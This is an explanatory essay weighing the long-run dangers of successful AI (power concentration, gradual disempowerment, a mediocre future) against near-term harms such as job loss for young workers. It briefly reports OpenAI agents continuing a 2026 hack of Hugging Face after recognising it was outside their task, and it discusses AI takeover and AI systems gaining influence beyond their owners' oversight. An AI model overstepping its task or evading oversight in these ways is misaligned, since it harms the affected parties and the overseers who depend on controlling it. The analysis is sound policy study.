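# The dangers of AI success and near-term AI harms: whether they compete for priority

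## What does it mean for AI to be dangerous because it succeeds?

The dangers of success in artificial intelligence (AI) are the long-run risks that remain, or grow, when AI is capable, widely used and does what its developers or operators intend. For example, a system that does everything its owner asks can leave other people worse off by giving the owner power over them that nobody can check. These risks differ from the harms of AI failure, such as a chatbot giving false medical advice or, on a far larger scale, an AI system pursuing its own goals and seizing control from humans, which researchers call takeover risk.

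Near-term harms are those that AI causes now or will probably cause within a few years, such as job loss, discrimination, fraud and AI-aided cyberattacks. Researchers, campaigners and officials disagree about how to divide their effort between these harms and AI's long-term effects. Some critics make the distraction argument, which is that talk of existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or its whole future) draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting today. Some people who work on the long-term effects think the stakes are far greater than any in the present.

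"Dangers of success" is a label for a family of arguments with no single originator. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, asked what would follow if his field reached its old goal of general-purpose AI, and traced the question to a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. But Russell worried about machines pursuing objectives that humans had specified badly, in which case people would succeed at building AI and then fail to control it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, came closer to the present sense by pointing to risks that fit neither accident nor misuse, such as the chance that AI upsets nuclear deterrence. *Alignment is not all you need*, a post from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, lists three problems that would remain even if the technical problem of control were solved (racing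 between developers, the distribution of power, and an economy that no longer needs human work) and adds that none of these concerns is new.

### Three senses of success

People who warn about AI's success have at least three different achievements in mind, and different dangers remain after each one.

Suppose that AI systems do their tasks well and that firms, public offices and households adopt them. Many institutions depend on some tasks taking effort. A planning office can read every objection it receives because each one takes somebody an evening to write. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) describes how, when AI removes that effort, comments, applications and filings can overwhelm offices designed for the volume that people produce unaided. This may happen even if every letter is accurate and every user is within their rights. *The AI Risk Spectrum*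 (2025) classes such effects as systemic risks, which arise from how AI fits into larger social and economic systems and can occur without any single AI system behaving badly.

Improving an AI product reduces the harm from its malfunctions but can increase the harm from its success. A more reliable medical chatbot gives less false advice, while a more reliable letter-writing tool produces a larger flood of letters. Better translation software likewise gives employers more reason to replace translators.

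An AI system is **intent-aligned** if it tries to do what its operator wants. Developers pursue this property largely to prevent AI takeover. The usual argument for takeover risk is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a very capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to acquire power and stop humans from interfering. A system that shared its operator's goals would not have that reason to act against the operator.

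Successfully aligned AI can still be dangerous because of what its operators want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities, and assumes that it is powerful enough to dominate humanity. An aligned AGI would pursue its operators' goals, even if those were thoughtless or malicious. A few people with a near-monopoly on it could take control of a country or the world, covertly or by persuading populations to accept them as leaders. This is the extreme form of power concentration, in which a small group uses advanced AI to gain lasting control over others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung credit the philosophers Simon Friederich and Yum with earlier versions of the argument. They add that such a takeover requires alignment to have succeeded at least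 partly, because operators could not carry it out with a system that ignores them. They treat the relation between alignment and misuse as a trade-off that varies with the technique and the social setting, and do not conclude that every gain in alignment increases the risk of misuse.

This argument has two gaps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that a full account must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The computer scientist Boaz Barak sets a lower bar in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), where he holds that life under the control of a small group of unelected humans is a bad future even if people are materially well off. That is a value judgement, so no forecast could confirm or refute it.

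The other gap concerns the word "aligned". One reader of the BlueDot post objected that if AI were aligned with human values, people would not need to keep economic power, because AI would manage resources for everyone's benefit. The post's author replied that he had meant intent alignment, and that a system could serve its creators' interests without being good for the world. The reply seems right. Anyone who counts AI as aligned only if it is good for humanity rules out the dangers of aligned AI by definition, and then has to say whose idea of the good it should follow. Großmann doubts that this question has one answer, since values differ between groups, conflict within them and change over time, partly because of AI itself.

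Großmann also argues that AI systems that are aligned individually may not be aligned as a group. He cites work by Shen and colleagues on teams of AI agents built from models trained to follow an ethical constitution. The teams achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but scored worse on the ethical criteria. He concedes that nobody had shown the individual agents to be perfectly aligned, so the result is suggestive at most.

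In one sense, success means that humanity gets through the arrival of advanced AI without extinction, takeover or any other permanent loss of control. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Introducing Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) that such a future could still fall far short of what was possible. His example is a common-sense utopia, a society like the present one but without its most glaring flaws and rich in the things people already want. Its inhabitants might be delighted with it, but MacAskill thinks it could be much closer in value to today's world than to the best future within reach.

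He puts the idea in a two-factor model. Let *S* be the probability of avoiding a future of roughly zero value, and let *F* be the value of the future if humanity does avoid one, as a fraction of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is then

*V* = *S* × *F*.

With MacAskill's illustrative figures, *S* = 0.8 and *F* = 0.1, the expected value is 0.08. Removing all risk to survival raises it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Leaving survival at 0.8 and making the surviving future as good as possible raises it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. This result depends heavily on the low figure for *F*, because complete success on flourishing gains more than complete success on survival exactly when *S* is greater than *F*. If the common-sense utopia were worth 0.9 of the best feasible future and *S* were still 0.8, complete success on survival would gain 0.18 and complete success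 on flourishing 0.08. MacAskill claims only that the two have comparable priority, because he is unsure how much anyone can do about flourishing.

Power concentration is also a danger in this third setting, where humanity survives the transition. MacAskill lists reducing it among the promising ways to improve such a future, because rule by a few people may last a very long time without ending in catastrophe. Malfunction and takeover, by contrast, have either not happened or done no permanent damage in any such future.

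Writers also disagree about what counts as failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies possible loss of control as a malfunction and labour-market impacts as a systemic risk, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes misaligned systems as working exactly as programmed while pursuing goals that nobody wanted. Both descriptions can be true of one system, because a program can run as coded without doing what its operator intended. OpenAI's agents clearly failed to do what their operator intended in the 2026 hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, which Großmann cites, because they recognised that the attack was outside their intended task and carried on. The dangers of success arise when a system does what its operator intended but harms other people, or harms the operator in ways the operator did not foresee.

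### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

Harm can come from AI that fails or AI that works, and either kind can arrive soon or much later. Discrimination by a hiring program is a failure that exists today, while an AI takeover is a failure that may be years away. A translator can lose work this year to software that does its job well, and the same software industry may much later put lasting power into a few hands. The categories "dangers of success" and "near-term harms" therefore don't divide AI's risks in two. Labour disruption belongs to both, because it comes from AI that works and can happen soon.

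The date is itself less simple than it looks. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how researchers used the two labels and found that a single author might define "near-term" by one standard and "long-term" by another. Miles Brundage, for example, had described near-term issues as those society was grappling with at the time, which is a matter of timing, and long-term issues as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced, which is a matter of technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions, each a spectrum:

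- *capabilities*: whether the issue concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones;
- *impacts*: whether the effects on society come at once or reach far into the future;
- *certainty*: whether people understand the issue fairly well or must speculate about it;
- *extremity*: whether researchers consider effects of every size or give priority to very large ones.

The labels might refer to capabilities or to impacts. Certainty and extremity may be better understood as motives for choosing a topic. The AI researcher Andrew Ng appealed to certainty when he compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Funders appeal to extremity when they give priority to risks that would affect more people more deeply. The two motives conflict because people tend to know least about the largest possible effects.

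Confusing the dimensions has caused misunderstandings. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by using a survey to argue that most experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's argument never assumed that such AI was close. Etzioni had addressed timing, but the dispute was about whether work on the problem today was important and could do any good.

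The table places labour disruption and power concentration on each dimension. The placements are rough, and each covers a range.

| Dimension | Labour disruption | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current systems already do some writing, translation and programming; replacing most workers would take more advanced ones | Current systems can help an official watch or pursue opponents; lasting dominance over rivals would probably take far more advanced ones |
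| Impacts | Begin now, and could last for generations if human work loses most of its value | Could begin within years; the main concern is that they would be hard to reverse |
| Certainty | Partly measured for some occupations, uncertain for the whole economy | Mostly a matter of argument and historical analogy |
| Extremity | From a hard year for one trade to the loss of most people's income from work | From a lopsided market to permanent rule by a few |

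The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found lower demand for easily replaced work such as writing and translation, and possible effects on junior workers, but no significant effect on overall employment so far, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. There is less evidence to measure on power concentration, though parts of it need no exotic technology. Barak's worry about authoritarian government is that AI systems would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to go after its political opponents.

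Labour disruption and concentration of power can each range from mild to severe. Comparing a few years of lost wages with permanent rule by a clique sets the mild end of one problem against the severe end of the other. If most people permanently lost their income from work, labour disruption would start to become gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that dividing issues into near-term and long-term would hide such cases, and asked whether injustices from algorithms already in use might have irreversible effects on inequality.

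Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) add in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the label "near-term" can suggest that people who work on discrimination are short-sighted, and "long-term" that people who work on control are far-sighted. They also consider both labels inaccurate, since discrimination will not go away soon and problems of control may do serious harm within a decade. The phrase "near-term harms" remains useful as long as it refers only to when the harm happens, not how long it lasts or how bad it gets.

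### The ranking argument

The claim that society must choose between these problems usually rests on scarcity. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, quote the AI researcher Mark Riedl, who objected to a public focus on extinction partly because research funding and attention are limited. They observe that too much weight on existential risk is a problem *if* scientific, public or regulatory attention is a scarce good, and that someone who accepts this might even conclude that it is right to suppress certain lines of work. Written out in full, the ranking argument has four premises and a conclusion:

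1. Dangers of success and near-term harms are both serious enough to deserve a response from policymakers.
2. Policy attention is limited.
3. Attention to one of them reduces attention to the other.
4. People can compare the two well enough to say which deserves more.
5. Therefore policymakers, and those who fund and advise them, should rank the two and allocate attention accordingly.

The argument does not settle which problem should take priority. Riedl's side prioritizes present harms, but someone persuaded by MacAskill's figures could accept all four premises and still prioritize the long run.

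Premises 2 and 3 are empirical. Premise 2 is about resources such as legislative time, news coverage and research money, which need not all be equally scarce. Premise 3 claims that a gain for one issue causes a loss for the other. This does not follow from premise 2, because a parliament with a fixed number of sitting days could find time for a new AI problem by dropping a debate on an unrelated subject. Bristow and colleagues list how far resources are zero-sum among the questions on which the two research communities disagree.

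Premise 1 mixes fact and value. The number of people who will lose their jobs and the likelihood that a small group will seize power are factual questions, though hard to forecast. Whether a comfortable population without political power has suffered a serious harm is a question of value, and Barak firmly holds that it has.

Premise 4 depends on forecasts too, but much of the disagreement over it is moral. Bristow and colleagues associate work on AI control with broadly utilitarian values, which count the interests of as many people as possible, including future generations. They associate work on present harms with egalitarian or prioritarian values, which give extra weight to people who are badly off. Two people could agree on every probability and still rank the problems differently because one thinks we owe more to the living than to people not yet born.

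The conclusion depends on a further value judgement, usually unstated, that those who control attention ought to direct it to whatever the comparison favours. A legislator who believes she has special duties to her constituents could accept premises 1 to 4 and still refuse to set her agenda by the ranking.

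## What could go wrong if AI does what its makers want?

The first premise of the ranking argument is that the dangers of AI success are serious enough to deserve a response from policymakers. To support it, one has to explain how AI that does what its makers want could leave people badly off, and for how long. A small group might use obedient AI to seize power. People might slowly lose influence without anyone seizing power. Or humanity might stay safe and free but end up with a future much worse than it could have had.

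### Power concentration

Rulers depend on people who can refuse them. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to hold the streets, officials to issue the orders, and a population that keeps working and paying tax. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that even totalitarian states must staff their security services with humans. A government also cannot do too much harm to the groups its soldiers come from, because the soldiers can overthrow it or let someone else do so.

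Advanced AI could remove this dependence. An intent-aligned system would obey even orders that most people would refuse. If it could also fight, run an administration and produce most of the economy's output, the controller would no longer need soldiers, officials and workers. Their refusal would then be little obstacle, and a small group could act without anyone else's consent. This is the mechanism behind the takeover argument that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take from Friederich. The argument assumes capability as well as obedience, because an obedient chatbot that couldn't do this work would leave the controller dependent on people.

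Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes much the same case in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI model that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and asks what would happen if a dictator or a rogue company controlled it. He writes that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the many people who carry out their orders will tolerate, and that AI would remove this limit. A swarm of armed drones could follow every citizen. Surveillance software could read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, and an AI companion that someone had used for years could persuade them to be loyal. An AI strategist, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", could plan how to use these tools.

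Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because it combines strong AI with autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. He ranks democracies with competitive AI second, because AI tools need few operators, which could let a government get round the safeguards that keep its army and intelligence services from turning on citizens. Undemocratic countries that host large datacentres come third, and AI companies, including his own, come fourth. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

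One reply is that other people will have AI too, and can defend themselves with drones that fight drones and software that stops attacks. Amodei answers that such defences need AI of comparable power, so safety depends on a balance between those who have it. That balance may not hold if the leader can pull further ahead by using each generation of AI to build the next. Even a stable balance would protect states only from one another, since each government could still use its AI against its own citizens, who would have nothing as powerful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that if several people had access to an AGI, any one of them could try to subjugate everybody else. This worry is less convincing, at least where defence can keep up with attack, because the others could use their own access to resist.

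Amodei would deny advanced chips to China, equip democracies with AI to defend themselves, and rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. His company, Anthropic, competes with the Chinese laboratories that a chip ban would slow. This is a reason to check his argument but doesn't refute it. *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, points to a more awkward problem in Anthropic's government work. The company has a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, and it supplies its model Claude to classified networks through partners such as Palantir, a data company whose software US immigration agents use to track down migrants. None of this crosses Amodei's red lines, but the article warns that his products could help strengthen autocracy at home.

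The warning fits his account of why democracies are dangerous. Legislators can restrict what a president may do with AI, but a system aligned with the president would not resist if the president ignored the restrictions. Judges, officials and voters would have to enforce them against a president who had that system's help.

Bostrom distinguishes transition risks, which a society faces while it moves from one condition to another, from state risks, which it faces for as long as it stays in a given condition. Takeover by misaligned AI is mainly a transition risk, because it should fall once developers know how to align their systems and do so. Abuse of aligned AI is a state risk. If, purely for illustration, the chance of a successful seizure of power were 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century without one would be 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. Over a long enough period, a constant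 annual risk of any size makes a seizure almost certain. But if better institutions halved the annual risk every ten years, the total chance of a seizure would never pass about 18%, and more than half of that risk would fall in the first decade.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a way of losing control in which nobody has to plan to take it. Their argument has six claims:

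1. People take part in large systems, such as economies, cultures and states, which broadly produce what people want. Nothing about these systems guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep the systems in line in two ways: explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
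4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes in any meaningful way, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the implicit influence in the second claim. A company that wants skilled staff has to offer conditions they will accept, and a state that wants productive taxpayers has to teach them to read, whether or not anyone in charge cares about them. Because this pressure has always been there, people can easily credit elections or good intentions with results that came partly from companies and states needing people.

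One causal chain runs from work to politics. A household's yearly income *Y* has three parts,

*Y* = *W* + *K* + *T*,

where *W* is wages, *K* is income from property such as shares, and *T* is what the state pays out in benefits. Kulveit and colleagues put the share of US output that goes to labour at about 60%, with little change for over a century, and consumer spending at about 70% of output. Suppose that AI replaces most paid work, so that *W* falls towards zero. Unless *K* and *T* make up the difference, households can buy less, and firms have less reason to make what households want. Strikes lose their force because employers have a substitute for the strikers. Boycotts weaken too, because ordinary customers account for less of what firms sell.

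As AI replaced human labour, governments would get more of their revenue from taxing AI profits and less from taxing people's work. They would then have less need for people to be healthy, educated and willing to comply, because their revenue would depend mostly on datacentres. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to oil-funded "rentier states", which can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite with oil money and have less need to listen to anyone else. The researchers expect that as citizens contributed less, governments would lose less by rolling back civil liberties.

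The economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, applies the same reasoning to economic and political elites. He argues that advanced economies built public schooling, pensions and unemployment insurance to stave off revolution after industrialisation. Elites who no longer needed workers would have an incentive to undo such reforms and none to support a basic income. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but extreme outcome. Amodei shares the concern, writing that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole and that the social contract may stop working if that need disappears.

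Wage figures may give little warning of a collapse. Amodei explains that when machines do 90% of a job, workers can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and their pay may rise. Mechanised farming at first raised farmers' wages in this way, and farm employment collapsed only when machines did nearly everything. The farmers then moved to factories, but he doubts workers will have a similar option if AI can also do the new jobs. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages grow for a time and then collapse before automation is complete. Their argument is therefore compatible with good pay today, which also makes it hard to test now.

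Many economists would answer that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, so even if AI is better at every task, both sides gain when each specialises in what it does relatively best. Amodei replies that if AI were thousands of times more productive, the small costs of dealing with a human worker could cancel the gain. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee any particular wage, so a person might always find work and still earn too little to live on.

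Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich or grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous. For example, an economy might produce 100 units a year and pay 60 of them in wages. If AI raises output to 1,000 while wages fall to 50 and the state hands out 200, people have 250 units, over four times as much as before, but their share of output has fallen from 60% to 25%. So far the disempowerment is only relative. But if AI firms then compete for land and energy until necessities cost five times as much, the 250 units buy only as much food, housing and heat as 50 used to. People can then afford less of these than they could with their original 60 units, even though output has risen tenfold.

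Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall, because people could no longer direct resources to the ends they chose. Somebody who cares mainly about living standards could disagree, but would still have a reason to worry, because people with a quarter of the economy's income are in a weaker position to stop the rise in prices than people with 60%.

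It is unclear who would gain the influence that people lose. If a firm owns the AI and shareholders own the firm, the likely winners are the shareholders. In that case gradual disempowerment is a slow route to power concentration. Kulveit and colleagues think that much of the influence could pass to AI systems themselves, because the systems would act too fast and on too large a scale for their owners to oversee, and some might in effect own themselves. This part of their case is more speculative, but the argument linking lost wages to unresponsive government doesn't depend on it, because most people lose their leverage whoever gains it.

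There is a similar argument about culture. A destructive ideology has always needed living people to spread it, so one that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, that limit weakens.

Aligning each AI system would not break the chain, because every step can happen while each system does what it was asked to do. Großmann extends his point about teams of agents, arguing that even an aligned group can do harm once it interacts with people and institutions. In his example, predictive policing software sends more officers to a district, the officers record more crime there, and the software uses the new records to send still more officers. Ensign and colleagues showed that this loop can keep escalating even if the records are accurate wherever police are present. Großmann's cases are local, and he doesn't try to show that such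 loops add up to a permanent loss of human influence. He concludes that societies should strengthen their institutions now, since a complete solution to alignment may never come.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual disempowerment is bad sociology. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but omit feedback that would limit it. People notice what is happening to them, argue about what it means and organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI. Workers who stand to lose their jobs to AI are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

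He also doubts that the process would be uniform. The European Union's tradition of social protection may help it absorb job losses, and the Chinese state can control deployment more tightly than the American state does. Within a country, people whose living depends on AI could form a political bloc against those it has displaced. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI becomes strong enough to redirect its development. A forecast of disempowerment could then provoke the resistance that prevents it.

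This is a good objection to any account in which society steadily becomes helpless. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether states, markets and culture might check one another, but answer that influence can flow either way. They give the example of tobacco companies, which used their wealth to shape public policy and attitudes for decades. They say much less about open revolt, which they expect AI-equipped security forces to foresee and suppress.

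Jedlička's paper gives good reason to expect conflict over AI, but much less reason to expect that ordinary people would win it. He says that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. The tactics that served workers better, above all the strike, worked because employers needed the workers back. If AI removes that need, these tactics will weaken just when people have most reason to use them. Resistance therefore has its best chance early, while firms and governments still rely on human work. Jedlička also allows that a suppressed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, that people could still lose control permanently, and that past escapes from technological traps may reflect survivorship bias.

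### Votes, shares and benefits

Even without a revolt, people might keep their influence through arrangements that don't depend on work. Retired people do little paid work, and many live largely on state pensions, but politicians court them because they vote. Norway is another hopeful case, since it was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A government's respect for its citizens evidently depends less on where its income comes from than the rentier-state comparison suggests.

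Both cases still include wage earners, though. Norwegians work and pay tax, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves. A vote also has force only if officials, judges and soldiers act on the result, and advanced AI could replace them too. Kulveit and colleagues describe a less visible failure in which elections continue but politicians rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them and explain what existing law means. If only another AI system can check the advice, voting the politicians out may change very little.

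A second solution is for everyone to own a substantial stake in AI companies, so that *K* could replace *W* in household income and people would gain from automation as owners. But wealth was already becoming more concentrated. Amodei calculates that John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of US output in his day, equivalent to some $600 billion now, and that Elon Musk had passed this by January 2026 with roughly $700 billion. He can imagine AI companies and their suppliers reaching a combined value of $30 trillion and creating personal fortunes in the trillions. Broad ownership would probably need deliberate policy, and shareholders who cannot follow what a company's AI is doing would receive income from it but have little control over it.

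Redistribution would work through *T*. Amodei favours progressive taxation, perhaps aimed at AI companies in particular, and warns billionaires that if they don't support a good version they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". But the warning works only while a mob can frighten billionaires, and he himself worries that ordinary people will lose that kind of leverage. Kulveit and colleagues raise a deeper problem, which is that people who depend on the state for their whole income lose their economic leverage over it and become subject to its leverage instead. Redistribution therefore solves the economic problem but leaves people dependent on the state staying responsive to them, and automation may be weakening that responsiveness at the same time.

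Votes, shares and benefits could all preserve human influence for a long time if people secured them while they still had bargaining power. Broad ownership looks the most durable, because a government would have to confiscate property from most of its population to undo it, whereas it can cut benefits in a budget. But property rights, like elections, depend on courts and police. None of these arrangements would survive if a small group had already gained control of the state in the way described earlier.

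### A safe future far below what was possible

Even if nobody seizes power and people keep their influence, MacAskill expects the future to fall far short of how good it could be, because he thinks only a narrow range of possible futures are very good.

Part of his case is historical. Societies that thought well of themselves have kept slaves and denied women legal rights, and it would be surprising if the present generation were the first without comparable blind spots. The treatment of animals in factory farms may be one. The future will also raise questions people have barely begun to consider, such as whether digital minds can suffer and have rights, how many new beings to create, and who should own resources beyond Earth. A society could be admirable in most respects and still get one of these wrong on an immense scale.

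The rest of the case depends on how the answers combine. If the value of a future behaves like a product of several factors, a low score on any one of them makes the total low. Suppose that six questions matter equally and a society achieves 70% of what is possible on each. Multiplying the scores gives 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.12 of the value of the best feasible future, close to MacAskill's illustrative figure of 0.1. Averaging them gives 0.7.

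A critic can therefore object that the target is narrow only on certain views of what makes a future good. Few people judge a life by multiplying the values of its parts, since poor health does not make life almost worthless for someone with close friends. Many people also think that good things have diminishing returns, so that a common-sense utopia of free, healthy and contented people already has most of what matters, and filling more of the universe with such people would add little. MacAskill answers that if bad things do not have diminishing returns, even though good things do, a single large wrong, such as the mistreatment of vast numbers of digital minds, could still cancel much of the good. This answer is strong against anyone who accepts that such minds can suffer, but it does little to show that a future without any great wrong would be mediocre.

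In a more everyday example, Amodei wonders whether an AI might watch its users constantly and tell them what to do and say, so that they led "good" lives without freedom or pride in their accomplishments. The users would have agreed to every step, and the companies would only have followed normal business incentives. He hopes that people can use trustworthy AI to foresee and prevent such outcomes, but that is a weak remedy when the problem is that people already rely on AI too much.

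### What would be hard to reverse

A bad outcome is much worse if nobody can undo it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats disempowerment as permanent only when no realistic means of restoring human influence remains. People who have delegated a great deal to AI may still have such means, including the right to decide, alternatives to the systems they use, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

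A mediocre future does best on this test. If its people are free and well informed, they can discover and correct their mistakes, and may move closer to MacAskill's distant target over centuries. It could still get locked in for two reasons. Some early choices become hard to change because so much comes to depend on them, as happened with railway gauges after the British Gauge Act of 1846. The first rules about property in space or the rights of digital minds might also be hard to change. AI might also change what people want. Großmann calls this "performative target shift", in which a system influences the values by which people later judge it. A society that had come to admire its own shortcomings would see no need to correct them, although it would have the power to.

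Gradual disempowerment is reversible at first but becomes harder to reverse each year. A firm or country that wanted to go back to human work would face competitors that still used AI. People would also lose the necessary skills. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in abilities that AI will soon match, and Carvalho adds that the young would have fewer successful people to learn from. After a generation, a country might be unable to staff its hospitals or ministries with people, even if its voters wanted to. The slow pace does leave time to notice and respond, provided that people act before they lose their leverage.

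Of the three dangers, power concentration would probably be the hardest to reverse once it was complete, because only it gives a group of people both a motive and the means to prevent its reversal. Dictatorships usually end when soldiers or officials defect, crowds protest, a foreign power intervenes or the dictator dies. Obedient AI could remove the threat of defections and protests. A large enough lead in AI would prevent foreign intervention, and an AI trained to carry on the regime's aims might make the dictator's death matter less. Until its power was complete, the group would still need engineers, chip suppliers and the cooperation of the existing state, and any of these could stop it. Afterwards, it could also make the other two dangers permanent by cutting off the benefits people had come to depend on or by fixing its own values in place for everyone else.

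## How large are the near-term harms, especially to workers?

The first premise of the ranking argument also includes the claim that near-term harms are serious. Of these harms, economists have measured labour disruption most closely. By late 2026 AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States, but young people's job prospects were worsening in the occupations most exposed to AI, and workers who lost exposed jobs were taking longer than others to find new ones. Economists still disagree about how much AI has contributed to these problems.

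### How AI removes work and creates it

Most jobs consist of many tasks, and AI usually takes over some of them before it can do them all. The hours of human work that an industry needs, *L*, are

*L* = *Q* × *h*,

where *Q* is the quantity it produces and *h* is the human hours in each unit. If AI halves the hours that go into a contract, clients must order twice as many contracts to keep the same number of lawyers busy. Lower prices will bring in some extra orders, but Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, doubts that firms would become twice as litigious if legal services cost half as much. The economist David Autor, whom Tawil quotes, thinks that demand for healthcare, education and software is much less limited.

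Automation can also raise demand in other industries, because customers who pay less for one thing have more to spend on others. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) illustrates this with corn. Machines have cut its price at the farm to about 10 cents a pound, yet a one-pound bag of corn chips costs $4, mostly because of transport, processing and shop work that machines do less well. Spending and jobs concentrate in these less automated steps. Workers as a group therefore do better if AI is far cheaper than they are at the tasks it takes over. If AI does a $100 task for $95, the worker loses $100 of income and the customer has only $5 more to spend elsewhere. If AI charges $1, the customer has $99 more.

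New technology also creates tasks. Tawil reports that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. He also cites a study in which Finnish firms that adopted automation between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23%, because they used the machines to make new products. Firms already need people to fit AI into their systems and check its output.

The people who lose work may not be the ones who get the new work. A translator whose clients switch to software gains little from a vacancy for an electrician at a datacentre. If two million people lose their jobs and two million others find one, total employment stays the same, but two million households have lost a wage. In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour-market analyst Guy Berger is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, and equally confident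 that it will cause large and often unpleasant changes in who does what work.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study first released in 2025 and since updated. It uses records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up. Software development and customer service are in the most exposed group.

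Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. (The 16% that Tawil quotes comes from an earlier version and a different calculation.) Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

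An 11% fall in employment among the young workers most exposed to AI barely changes total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the sample in November 2022, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. The fall removes roughly 0.5% of all the jobs in the sample (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.11). Employment in the whole sample grew by 6% over the period, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

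Firms made the reduction mostly by hiring fewer young people, and did not dismiss them more often. Base pay hardly changed. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people used Anthropic's model Claude to do whole tasks for them. It was flat or rising where people mostly used Claude as an assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, than knowledge people learn on the job.

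The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and some of their own checks weaken the case that it did. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points once the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. If graduates had a bad few years for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. But if AI hurts graduates because it replaces what they learned at university, the adjustment removes part of the effect it should measure.

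Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. But by November 2022 they had already returned to about their pre-pandemic position relative to other occupations, so a return to normal can't explain why they kept falling for more than three years afterwards.

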